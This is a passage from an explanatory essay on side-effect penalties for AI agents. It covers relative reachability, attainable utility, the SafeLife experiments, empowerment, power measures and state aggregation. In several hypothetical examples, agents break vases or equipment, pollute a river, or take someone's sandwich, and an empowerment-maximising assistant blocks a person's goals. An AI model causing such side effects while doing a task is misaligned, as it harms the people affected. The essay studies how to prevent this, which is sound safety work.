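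According to the chaos objection, every action, including doing nothing, is irreversible and leads to a future with different exact states. The saturation calculation, in which walking around the vase and breaking it had the same penalty, rests on this assumption. Krakovna considers chaos the least serious of the three problems because it depends on treating exact states as goals. Suppose the only two goals are "there is an intact vase" and "there is a broken vase". An agent that walks around the vase can still achieve both, however the air moves, so its penalty is 0. An agent that breaks the vase can no longer achieve one of the two, so its penalty is 1/2. Chaos is therefore not a problem for this penalty once the designer has goals that ignore irrelevant detail, but finding such goals is the original problem.

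A later version of the complaint about chaos concerns computation. All these penalties require the agent to predict what would happen after it acts and what would have happened if it had done nothing. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that an agent can't make these predictions accurately outside simple environments, because it sees only part of its surroundings and its errors accumulate. In a system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors spoil a forecast within days. They consider the future-task method the most vulnerable to this problem, since its baseline requires the agent to simulate a world in which it has been idle from the start. The versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that they examine start the simulation from the previous step. They also think attainable utility may cope better with partial observation, because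 an agent can learn to estimate future reward without seeing the full state.

Schimpf and Fluri offer arguments but no experiments. Their objection is also in tension with the one about irrelevant factors. An agent that can't perceive individual molecules has no separate goals for their positions, so limited perception removes some near-duplicate goals, but it also makes the agent's predictions less accurate. A designer can't answer both objections just by giving the agent better or worse sensors, and worse sensors might also miss something important, such as poisonous gas.

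### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

Krakovna credited the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with the claim that a value-free penalty can't be useful. Shah thinks it is hard for a penalty to meet three requirements at once. It should be objective (not depend on human values), safe (prevent every catastrophic outcome), and useful (leave the agent able to do worthwhile work). He thinks designers of side-effect penalties have aimed for objectivity and safety and have said little about usefulness.

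The requirements conflict because useful work and catastrophes both change the world a great deal, and an objective penalty can distinguish them only by the size or kind of the change. Shah expects that an attainable-utility penalty strict enough to block catastrophic plans would also block most interesting ones, and that relaxing it enough to permit the interesting plans would also permit catastrophic ones.

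This is a claim about the scaling factor $\beta$. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said the usual way to set $\beta$ is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent begins to act. The designer hopes to reach a range in which the agent does its task and still avoids side effects. The gridworld with the box had such a range, but Krakovna said it was unclear whether more complex environments would have one, and a designer who lowered $\beta$ in large steps might miss it. If Shah is right, a value-free penalty has no such range for the tasks that matter most.

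The example of the room with ten irreplaceable grains of dust supports his view, because any $\beta$ low enough to let the agent cross the floor gave it almost no reason to spare the vase. His general claim remains an expectation, though, and a penalty that responded to the right features of a catastrophe could in principle avoid the conflict.

Preventing catastrophes is less demanding than preventing every harmful side effect, but a penalty that prevents only catastrophes limits what people can use the agent for. An agent that may cause any lesser harm is a poor choice for designing a better household gadget. It might be worth using only when the task itself reduces some much larger risk.

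### Empowerment and the board of switches

A formal result about irrelevant detail comes from a neighbouring field. Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much someone's actions can influence future states. If actions have certain outcomes, it equals

$$\log_2(\text{number of distinct sequences of states the person can bring about})$$

so each additional bit doubles the number of possible sequences. Researchers have proposed assistants that keep a person's empowerment high, in the hope of helping people without having to learn their goals.

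In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that this can go badly wrong. They note that people have few goals compared with the number of possible world states, and care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies. In their example, a person stands in a hall with $N$ rooms leading off it and wants to enter one. The hall also has $m$ switches that are irrelevant to any goal. At each of $T$ steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. The assistant can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

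In an example with four rooms, seven switches and three steps, when the switches work, the person can flip one of them or leave the board alone at each step. These eight distinguishable options give $8^3 = 512$ possible sequences, or 9 bits. When the rooms are open, a person who enters a room stays there. The person can enter one of the four rooms at one of the three steps or stay in the hall throughout, which gives $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ possible sequences, or about 3.70 bits.

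An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person can't achieve any of the four goals. With the other setting, the person could have achieved whichever goal they had. In general the two scores are

$$\text{switches: } T\log_2(m+1) \qquad\qquad \text{rooms: } \log_2(NT+1)$$

The switches always score higher if there are at least $N+1$ of them, and the margin has no upper limit. With a hundred switches and ten steps, they score about 66.6 bits, compared with 5.4. Choosing among four goals takes only 2 bits, so nearly all of the influence the assistant protects is useless to the person.

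Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, carried out the mathematical derivations under one author's direction. A reader can check this result by counting the sequences. It shows that such environments exist, but not how common they are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 situations in random one-step environments where every outcome was one of the person's possible goals, so there was no irrelevant detail. The ranking by empowerment still only roughly matched the ranking by a score based on the person's chances of achieving each goal, with an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. Irrelevant detail is thus one of several reasons why empowerment and the ability to achieve goals can diverge.

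Empowerment differs from a side-effect penalty in that the assistant seeks as much of it as possible, while a penalty discourages departures from a baseline. Empowerment also concerns the person's influence, while the usual penalties measure what the agent itself can achieve. Krakovna pointed out in the AXRP interview that using empowerment to limit side effects would require adding a baseline. Without one, the agent would gain by stopping other people from using up options. For example, it might take away someone's sandwich because an eaten sandwich leaves fewer things to do with it.

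Relative reachability can be applied to the same hall, modified to measure what the person can reach. In the baseline, the rooms are open and the switches work. The person can be in five places, and the seven switches have 128 settings, so there are 640 states, all reachable given enough time. Blocking the rooms leaves 128 states reachable, for a penalty of 0.80. Freezing the switches leaves only five, for a penalty of about 0.99. An agent that had to do one or the other would again block the rooms.

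The order is again wrong because the measure counts every setting of the switches as worth preserving, but the distortion is much smaller. The penalty for blocking the rooms is 0.80 however many switches there are, because each place in the hall has the same number of switch settings, so that number cancels out. The penalty for freezing the switches cannot exceed 1, so it is at most 1.25 times the penalty for blocking the rooms, whereas in the shard example sealing the vase had about fifty times the penalty of breaking it. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against maximising a count of options, but weaker evidence against penalties that average over them.

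### Krakovna's reply

Krakovna accepts that a useful penalty probably needs some information about human values, but she doesn't think this rules penalties out. In her view, a penalty doesn't have to be value-free to be worthwhile, as long as designers can build it more easily than they can solve value learning in general, which means teaching an agent what people want in all situations. For instance, a designer could choose reward functions that cover a broad sample of what people care about, and rely on the penalty to protect similar things the sample left out. She expects this to be difficult, but probably easier than general value learning. She also sees promise in inferring preferences from the starting state.

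A sceptic can answer that once a designer has to learn people's preferences, the agent might as well pursue those preferences without a separate penalty. Krakovna raised this objection in the AXRP interview and said she was not very certain of the answer. She suggested that a separate penalty might still make the agent's reward easier to interpret, because people could see which part of it was meant to keep the agent's impact low. That would be a reason to have a penalty even if it were no easier to build.

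## The view that all goals should count equally

Defenders of equal counting can grant that most goals in a fine-grained set are trivial, but argue that serious damage makes trivial goals harder to achieve along with important ones. For example, a robot that burns out its motor can no longer fetch medicine or rearrange dust. Defenders can also argue that a designer who doesn't know what people want has no grounds for giving one goal more weight than another.

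### Shared losses

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can correct the reward function immediately, but the equipment is still broken, which makes any later task that needs it harder. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the general claim that such mistakes greatly affect the ability to optimise a wide range of reward functions.

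If that is right, a small random sample of goals is enough, even if nobody wants any of the goals in it. Suppose an action makes a fraction $p$ of all goals noticeably harder to achieve. A random sample of $n$ goals then includes at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.9$, one goal is enough 90% of the time, and for $p = 0.5$, five goals are enough 97% of the time.

The weights would also matter little. If an action reduces every goal's attainable utility by 60% to 70%, any weighted average of those losses is also in that range, so even a million near-duplicate goals could not move the penalty outside it.

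In their SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues prove half of what the argument needs. Suppose the agent can certainly get from one state to another in $k$ steps, and back again in $k$ steps. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

Attainable utility is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the value Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife, and $k = 5$, the difference is at most 14% of that maximum. Damage that the agent can quickly undo therefore has a small penalty, whichever goals the designer samples. The argument also depends on irreversible damage having a large penalty for most goals, which is a hypothesis. Turner and colleagues suspect that attainable utility is heavily correlated across reward functions, so that an action that lowers it in general usually lowers it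 for any one goal.

The hypothesis is plausible when the agent gains or loses some general means of getting things done, such as mobility, energy or the time before someone switches it off. It is much less plausible when the agent destroys one thing and can still do plenty of other things. In the shard example, sealing the vase affects nearly every goal and breaking it affects only two, so a small random sample of goals includes some affected by the sealing but usually none affected by the breakage.

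The argument also assumes that damage to other people's prospects also affects the agent's own. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary goals do not reflect. For example, a warehouse robot could pollute a river it will never visit without making any of its own goals harder to achieve.

### The SafeLife test

The main experimental support comes from SafeLife, a set of game worlds that Wainwright and Eckersley (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019) built to test whether agents avoid side effects. The worlds follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which can turn a small disturbance into a large one. Each square of a grid holds a living or a dead cell. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. All other cells stay as they are.

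The agent walks around the grid and can create or remove living cells next to it. It earns three points for each new living cell in a marked blue area, one for each unwanted red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. It earns nothing for green cells, which often lie beside the cells it has to change. Many green patterns are fragile, so a careless agent destroys them. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new living cells at random.

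Wainwright and Eckersley expected spawners to cause particular trouble for penalties based on reachability, because nearly every state in a level with spawners occurs only once. The same is true of the dusty room in which no pattern recurs.

Their side-effect score compares how often each square holds a green cell, rather than comparing exact states. They let the level run on after the agent has finished, record 1,000 successive states, and calculate this frequency for each square. They do the same for a copy of the level in which the agent did nothing. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of frequencies, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell by $d$ squares counts as $\tanh(d/5)$, and creating or removing a cell counts as 1.

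A green cell adds more to the score the farther away it ends up, from about 0.2 at one square to about 0.96 at ten, which is nearly as much as a destroyed cell adds. Two randomly flickering regions with similar densities also get a low score, even if no frame of one ever matches a frame of the other.

Wainwright and Eckersley wanted a score that agrees with human intuition, so they chose which details to smooth over and which colour to count. Those choices are reasonable for a test, and they warn researchers not to train agents on the score. The experiments can therefore show whether a penalty without this information still protects what the score measures.

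### One random goal

Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal. They first had their agent move at random for 100,000 steps and stored shrunken, grayscale images of the screen. They used these images to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. In the main experiments, the network compressed each image into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward although nobody had chosen what it should represent.

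The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect after each possible action. It spent the remaining 3.9 million steps learning its actual task, with a penalty whenever an action changed that amount compared with doing nothing. The penalty's scaling factor rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a strong penalty too early may stop acting.

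Turner and colleagues compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty, one trained with PPO and the other with DQN, both standard learning algorithms. A third took its auxiliary reward from the random projection instead of the learned code. The fourth had a simpler penalty that grew with the difference between the current cells and the starting ones. The table gives each agent's side effects as a percentage of the PPO agent's.

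| Task | Learned code: side effects | Learned code: task reward | Random projection: side effects | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | higher than PPO | slightly reduced | few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal | no real change | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower than PPO | slightly worse than learned code | fewer side effects than learned code, less reward |
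| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% | 52% | usually no reward at all |

The starting-state penalty worked well against side effects on the first three tasks because nothing there changes at random, so the agent usually caused any change to a cell. The levels with spawners are a more informative test of irrelevant detail because cells appear there whatever the agent does. The agent with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically on these levels. The agent with the learned code caused far fewer side effects than the PPO agent and earned more reward.

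Speed can't explain all the results. With spawners, this agent's episodes were a third shorter than the PPO agent's, which gave it less time to do damage. But on the static levels with more green cells, its episodes were longer, at about 780 steps compared with 472, and it still caused fewer side effects.

The results are limited because Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the same eight levels it trained on, and performance varied with the set of levels. When they repeated the easiest building task as part of a wider comparison of settings, the standard configuration caused just over half as many side effects as the PPO agent, a much weaker result than the 28% in the table.

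### Equal weights or compression

The wider comparison is the best evidence on why the method worked. Turner and colleagues tried codes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers. When a code had more than one number, each auxiliary reward was a sum of the code's numbers with random weights between 0 and 1. They also tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 auxiliary rewards, and training sets ranging from eight levels to an unlimited supply of new ones.

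For each size of training set, even the worst configuration with a penalty caused fewer side effects than the PPO agent. Larger codes generally led to more side effects, although a code of 16 numbers did well when every level was new. More surprisingly, agents with more than two auxiliary rewards did poorly. In the earlier gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects, and the gridworld with the box had needed about five of them.

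Uniform weighting is unlikely to explain this success, because a single goal leaves nothing to weight and adding goals to the average made the results worse. Turner and colleagues found that agents had more trouble learning rewards based on larger codes, so poor estimates may have hidden some benefit of averaging over more goals. They had no firm explanation for the poor results with several rewards. The shared-loss hypothesis does fit the success of one goal, because if most goals suffer together, measuring one is enough.

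A penalty that treats every image as a separate goal, with its own independent reward, gives unrelated rewards to two images that differ in one pixel. An autoencoder compresses each image into a code, and all images with the same code get the same reward. It learns to keep the information most useful for reconstructing the image. In SafeLife, that probably includes the broad pattern of living cells, which is close to what the score measures. In a room with a flickering television, the same training could produce a code that records the static on the screen but omits a vase the agent might break.

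The random projection partly separates these explanations. It removes the learned code but still shrinks the image, and changing one pixel still changes its reward only slightly. Turner and colleagues take the projection's weak result on the easiest task as a possible sign that the learned code supplies useful structure. The experiments are good evidence that a designer can reduce side effects without listing them, but not that fine-grained goals should be weighted equally, because neither kind of reward treats each image as a separate goal.

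Nobody appears to have published a replication. Other researchers have changed the method or the information available to the agent. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a virtual safety agent on SafeLife's own side-effect signal, which the original method tried to do without. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists three weaknesses of the original penalty: the agent must compute the best attainable result for every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose the scaling factor, and there is no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

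### Neutrality between goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026) give a precise version of the defence from ignorance in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which concerns assistants that protect people's power. They define power as the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. They do not want the assistant to rely on guesses about which goals a person has, because goals change and nobody can reliably identify them. Their working hypothesis is that an assistant can be safe and useful without knowing a person's goals.

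For each possible goal $g$, $C_g$ is the discounted probability that the person attains it. $C_g$ is 1 if the person has already attained the goal and 0 if they have no chance of doing so. Each step of waiting multiplies $C_g$ by a factor below 1. The calculation uses a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal, including the mistakes they would make.

Heitzig and Potham then set out conditions that a measure of individual power should meet. Neutrality is the one that requires equal counting, since it makes power depend only on how many goals have each value of $C_g$, not on which goals they are. Suppose someone can keep a vase intact with certainty and move a grain of dust to the left with probability 1/2. Swapping the two probabilities would not change that person's power.

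The other conditions fix the formula. Adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing, and reliable control is worth more than unreliable control, so a choice between two certain outcomes is better than a choice between two coin tosses. Where two parts of someone's life don't interact, and each goal combines one aim from each part, the power in the two parts adds up. Together with some technical conditions, these lead to

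$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $I$ is the person's power in bits and $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that sets how much reliability matters. With $\zeta = 2$, a certain goal contributes 1 to the sum and one with an even chance contributes only 1/4. Someone who can certainly attain any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits, so doubling the number of goals adds one bit.

Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$ partly for symmetry. If chance alone decides among $k$ equally likely outcomes, the person's power is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. Setting $\zeta$ to 2 makes this $-\log_2 k$, while complete control over the outcome gives $\log_2 k$.

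As with empowerment, the assistant tries to raise this measure, but Heitzig and Potham also suggest using it to limit what an assistant may do while working for someone. The paper contains proofs and small worked examples but no experiments.

### The vase in bits

The logarithm solves one of the problems with a uniform average. Ignoring delays, suppose each goal specifies whether a vase is intact or broken and which of two positions each of $m$ grains of dust occupies, and the person can attain every combination. There are $2 \times 2^m$ goals, so the person has $m+1$ bits of power. After the vase breaks, $2^m$ goals remain attainable and the person has $m$ bits. Breaking the vase therefore removes one bit of power, however many grains of dust there are.

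The general reason is that the sum over combined goals splits into a product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If $v$ stands for the vase's condition and $d$ for the dust pattern,

$$I = \log_2 \sum_v C_v^{\,\zeta} + \log_2 \sum_d C_d^{\,\zeta}$$

Breaking the vase changes only the first term. Earlier losses don't reduce this change, so the hundredth vase counts as much as the first. With a uniform average, breaking the vase after ten irreplaceable grains were gone raised the penalty by only 1/2048, but here it still reduces the person's power from one bit to zero.

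But an irreplaceable grain is also worth one bit. Suppose the assistant can either walk through the vase or take a detour that permanently brushes away ten grains. The person loses one bit if the assistant walks through the vase and ten if it takes the detour, so the assistant breaks the vase. The logarithm keeps the vase's value constant but doesn't make it greater than a grain's.

It also doesn't help when exact dust patterns never return. In the ten-step branching example, each first action led to a separate set of 29,524 states. If the person controls the later steps and each state is a goal, they have about 14.8 bits whether the first action is to take the detour or break the vase.

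In the shard example, the logarithm makes the distortion worse. With a hundred arrangements of the shards, breaking the vase reduces the number of attainable goals from 102 to 100, a loss of about 0.03 bits. Sealing it reduces the number to one, a loss of about 6.7 bits. The second loss is more than 230 times the first, compared with about 50 times under the uniform average. Without the extra arrangements, the two losses would be equal.

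### Less protection for people with more trivial options

An assistant that deals with several people has to combine their power into one total. Heitzig and Potham want the total to favour those who have least, so they use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ sets how strongly the total favours the least powerful. Each person contributes $2^{-\xi I_h}$ to the sum, which shrinks rapidly as their power grows.

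Suppose Anna and Ben each have three devices that they can switch on or off independently. That gives each of them eight goals, or three bits. The assistant's model of Ben's home also includes ten grains of dust that he can move, so his score is 13 bits, although he doesn't care about the dust. With $\xi = 1$, permanently disabling their devices has the following effects.

| What the assistant disables | Fall in the total $P$ |
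|---|---|
| One of Anna's devices | 0.999 bits |
| One of Ben's devices | 0.0014 bits |
| All three of Ben's devices | 0.0098 bits |

An assistant that had to choose would disable everything Ben cares about before it disabled even one of Anna's devices, because Ben would still have ten bits of dust and would therefore count as far more powerful than Anna.

Heitzig and Potham intend the formula to protect a person's last bit of choice very strongly. They prove that with $\xi = 1$, no gain to one other person who starts with one bit can make up for reducing someone from one bit to zero. With $\xi = 3$, the same holds for gains to as many as seven others. Ben never benefits from this protection because his dust keeps him well above one bit. Heitzig and Potham also require that an infinitely powerful person have no effect on the total, so Ben's weight approaches zero as the model includes more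 movable dust.

If everyone has the same amount of independent trivial choice, the problem disappears. Adding $D$ bits to each person's power raises $P$ by $\xi D$ in every situation, so all comparisons stay the same. The distortion comes from differences between people, which could arise simply because the model describes one person's surroundings in more detail, for instance if that person's home has more sensors.

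The model of human mistakes provides a partial safeguard. Someone who chooses from a very long menu is more likely to pick the wrong item, so each goal becomes less attainable. Heitzig and Potham calculate that beyond a certain length, extra items reduce measured power. With $\zeta = 2$ and a moderately reliable person (a rationality parameter of 3 in their model), measured power peaks at about 19 items. But a person who moves one grain of dust at a time never faces a long menu, so the safeguard does little about goals involving dust.

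Heitzig and Potham recognise some of the danger. They call for independent testing of the whole approach and list the granularity of the world model and the choice of potential goals among the possible sources of failure. In an appendix, they warn of distortions if the set of goals divides some aims into many more variations than others.

They suggest instead making every state a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. The counts then depend on how finely the model divides the world into states, as in the shard example. They also propose taking possible goals from what large language models have learned about the goals people generally have. That could keep most dust patterns off the list, but human interests would then have shaped the list before its goals were counted equally.

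### Counting options in economics

Economists reached a similar result when they tried to measure freedom of choice. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) compare sets of options by how much freedom they offer, regardless of how good the options are. They prove that three plausible conditions leave only one possible ranking, in which the set with more options always offers more freedom, a principle they call "naive".

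Their first condition is that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because none of them offers a choice. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) point out that this can be reasonable even if one option is clearly better than another, provided the ranking concerns only freedom. The second condition is that two options offer more freedom than either one alone. The third, independence, is that adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them offers more freedom.

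Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the same ranking when every goal is either certain or impossible. Every $C_g$ is then 1 or 0, and $I$ is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals. Their formula extends the counting rule to goals that a person can attain only with some probability or after a delay.

The usual objection concerns options that are nearly identical. Suppose one traveller can take a train or a blue car, and another can take a red car or a blue car. Most people would say the first traveller has more freedom, but the conditions imply they have the same amount. Under the first condition, the train alone offers as much freedom as the red car alone. Under independence, adding the blue car to both sets cannot change that.

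Independence is the doubtful step. The blue car adds a real alternative for someone who could only take the train, but almost nothing for someone who already had a red car. Adding cars in more colours would eventually give the second traveller the higher score by any margin, just as describing more arrangements of shards made a broken vase seem to offer many options.

Barberà and colleagues suggest that someone deciding under uncertainty may want to ignore how many states of the world lead to a given outcome, because the number may only reflect an arbitrary way of dividing up the possibilities. The number of options can be arbitrary in the same way. Pattanaik and Xu's proof means that anyone who accepts the first two conditions but rejects the counting rule has to give up independence, and then needs some way of telling which options are alike.

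## The view that near-identical states should be merged

One way to handle near-identical options is state aggregation, which treats a group of similar states as a single state. A hundred arrangements of a broken vase's shards then count as one goal. The penalty formula does not change, but the difficulty is now in choosing the rule that forms the groups.

### Averaging over groups

The designer first chooses a rule that sorts the states into groups. A program then works out how surely and how soon the agent can get to any state in each group, and averages the losses over the groups:

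$$d_{agg}(\text{current};\ \text{baseline}) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} \max\big(R(\text{baseline}; c) - R(\text{current}; c),\ 0\big)$$

where $C$ is the number of groups. The number of states in a group no longer appears in the formula.

In the shard example, suppose the rule puts all $m$ arrangements of the shards into one group, and the intact vase and the sealed vase each in its own group. From the baseline, the agent can reach all three groups. If the agent breaks the vase, it can then reach only the broken group, and if it seals the vase, it can reach only the sealed group. Each act puts two of the three groups out of reach, so each has a penalty of 2/3, whatever $m$ is. A scaling factor $\beta$ between 1.5 and 15 again allows the sealing and prevents the breakage.

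Grouping states by the vase's condition also corrects the penalties in the dusty rooms. Brushing away ten irreplaceable grains then has no penalty, and breaking the vase afterwards has a penalty of 1/2 instead of 1/2048. The grouping also removes saturation where dust patterns never return, because it leaves just two goals, an intact vase and a broken one, as in the reply to the chaos objection.

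These results depend on a rule that groups the states correctly. If the rule sorted the shard arrangements into five kinds of pile, there would be seven groups, and the penalties would be 2/7 for breaking the vase and 6/7 for sealing it. Even when every group gets equal weight, someone or something has still chosen the weights.

A rule can also merge states that look alike but offer the agent different options. A loose vase and one glued to its shelf may look identical. If a program treats them as one state, it will treat both vases as movable or both as immovable, and it will be wrong about one of them.

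### Bisimulation

Bisimulation avoids this last mistake by comparing what can happen next. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, take their definition from earlier work by Givan, Dean and Greig. Two states $s$ and $s'$ are equivalent if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

$$r_s^a = r_{s'}^a \quad \text{and} \quad P_s^a(C) = P_{s'}^a(C)$$

Here $r_s^a$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_s^a(C)$ is the probability that the action leads into group $C$. The definition depends on the groups it defines, so a program starts with all states in one group and splits it. It first separates states with different rewards, then repeatedly separates states with different probabilities of entering the current groups, until no group splits further.

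Tiny differences in rewards or transition probabilities can break exact equivalence. Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states and one action. If no state earns a reward, all four are equivalent. If one state earns even a tiny reward, it forms its own group, and any two of the others are equivalent only if they have exactly the same chance of moving to it. Probabilities estimated from data will almost never match exactly, so the rule would merge hardly any states.

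Their graded version, the bisimulation metric, measures how far two states are from being equivalent:

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \left( c_R\,\rho_a + c_T\,\kappa_a \right)$$

For each action $a$, $\rho_a$ is the gap between its rewards in the two states, and $\kappa_a$ is the Kantorovich distance between its probability distributions over next states from each. This is the earth mover's distance used in SafeLife's side-effect score, except that moving probability from one state to another is weighted by $d$, the distance that the formula itself defines. The constants $c_R$ and $c_T$ set the importance of rewards and of later states. The program starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle. A designer can then choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and group states that lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The calculation needs a lot of computation, because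 the number of operations grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of states. A room with one vase and ten grains of dust has 2,048 states, and the fourth power of that is about 18 trillion.

The serious problem with using bisimulation in a side-effect penalty is that it compares states by their rewards. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for reaching a door quickly, and a vase in its path does not slow it down. The same movements then earn the same rewards whether the vase is intact or broken. The distance between the two states is exactly zero, so bisimulation merges them however small the tolerance. States end up grouped only by the robot's position, so breaking the vase carries no penalty, just as trivial changes to dust carry none.

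Other rewards produce other groups. If a designer supplies several reward functions, two states are equivalent only if they match under all of them.

| Reward used to compare states | Does the rule merge an intact and a broken vase? | Does it merge two dust patterns? |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward everywhere | Yes | Yes |
| Quick arrival at the door | Yes | Yes |
| An intact vase | No | Yes |
| A separate reward function for each state | No | No |

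Only the third row gives the designer what the penalty needs, and the designer had to name the vase to get it. The last row reproduces the original set of fine-grained goals.

Recent versions of the metric keep this dependence on reward. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses a form that compares two states only under a particular policy:

$$d^\pi(s,s') = c_R\,|r_s^\pi - r_{s'}^\pi| + c_T\, W_1(d^\pi)(P_s^\pi, P_{s'}^\pi)$$

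where $r_s^\pi$ and $P_s^\pi$ are the reward and the next-state probabilities under policy $\pi$, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, another name for the Kantorovich distance. A neural network then learns codes for the states whose distances match these values, with the aim of keeping the features relevant to the task. That suits an agent with one task. For a penalty it widens the trap, because it may also merge a working lamp with a broken one if the current policy never uses the lamp, even if another policy could earn reward with it.

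*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two other faults. The usual definition of the reward gap is too imprecise to distinguish some situations, and the fixed constants don't adjust as the importance of rewards and later states changes during training. The paper's revised metric corrects both, and it reports good results on two standard sets of simulated control tasks. But a more precise reward gap cannot distinguish two vases that don't affect the reward.

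Neural networks make these methods usable on images but somewhat less reliable. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such method, DBC, as more robust to distractions but prone to codes that collapse or explode. If the codes collapse, different states get nearly identical codes and would be merged regardless of the metric distance between them.

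*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the theory to undiscounted rewards and shows how to group states around chosen centre states. The construction requires a bound on how much a chosen value function differs between states. A designer who wanted to protect vases would have to choose a value function that depends on the vases.

### Keeping only what the agent can influence

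The designer can also group states by controllability, without using reward. This means dividing each state into a part that the agent's actions affect and a part that changes independently, then ignoring the latter. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) builds this division into the usual model of reinforcement learning, under the name Partially Controllable Markov Decision Process.

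When the agent sees only images, it has to learn to separate what it can control from what it cannot. The model in *CF-JEPA* (2026) splits its internal description of an image into a controllable and an uncontrollable part and uses only the controllable part to choose actions. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), researchers trained representations on a form of empowerment and added random noise to three simulated environments, one of which had two real dimensions and five of noise. The learned representations ignored the noise, kept the features relevant to control, and improved performance on later tasks in all three environments.

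Such a method solves the problem of the vase in front of a flickering television. The agent cannot influence the static, so a correct division keeps the vase's condition and discards the static. The penalty for breaking the vase returns to 1/2, even if breaking it uncovers ten more flickering pixels. The method also discards dust that a draught rearranges regardless of what the agent does.

A robot choosing how to act may need information about things it can't influence. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) points out that a method based on controllability cannot keep such features, and that only a method with access to reward can distinguish them from noise. *CF-JEPA* acknowledges a related limit that arises when something blocks the view of the task. These limits matter less for a side-effect penalty, because no action can damage a feature that really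 changes independently of the agent, and the agent can use a fuller description of the state for the task itself.

The danger is mistaking a delayed effect for an independent change. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* calls a feature controllable if its next value depends on the present action. Suppose a vase can break only by falling off the end of a conveyor belt. An agent that puts it on the belt causes the breakage, but the agent's action at the moment the vase falls makes no difference. A one-step test would therefore classify the vase's condition as uncontrollable and discard it. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025), which presents a method for finding independently controllable variables in images, notes that some relevant variables are not controllable within one step, or at all.

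Even trivial dust passes the test if the agent can scatter it. In the room where the agent's sleeve permanently removes ten grains, the method keeps every grain, and breaking the vase afterwards still has a penalty of only 1/2048. The agent can rearrange the shards too, so sealing the vase still has about fifty times the penalty of breaking it. If each action stirs the air differently, even drifting dust counts as controllable, so saturation remains.

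### Credit for near misses

In an appendix to the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest leaving the states separate and giving the agent credit for getting close to a target. They intended this for large state spaces, where an agent may be able to reach states similar to the target but not the target itself. Similarity-based reachability is

$$R_{\gamma,\delta}(x; s) = \max_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(x_t,\, s)}\right]$$

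where $x_t$ is the agent's state after $t$ steps and $\delta$ is a distance between states. The credit $e^{-\delta}$ is 1 for the target itself and approaches 0 for very distant states. Without discounting, reachability is the highest average credit that the agent can secure in the long run. If the distance between any two different states is infinite, near misses earn nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues show that the formula reduces to ordinary reachability. (Their proof assumes that an agent can stay in the target state once it arrives.)

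In the room where exact dust patterns never return, let any two dust patterns be 0.1 apart, and let a difference in the vase's condition add 3. The agent then gets a credit of about 0.905 if only the dust differs from the target and 0.045 if the vase differs as well. Suppose the average covers target states, half of which have an intact vase, and the agent carries on indefinitely. After the detour, it can do as well on every target as it could from the baseline, so the penalty is 0. After breaking the vase, it loses about 0.86 on every target with an intact vase, so the penalty is 0.43. With exact states as goals, both acts had a penalty of 1/3 in the ten-step version of this room.

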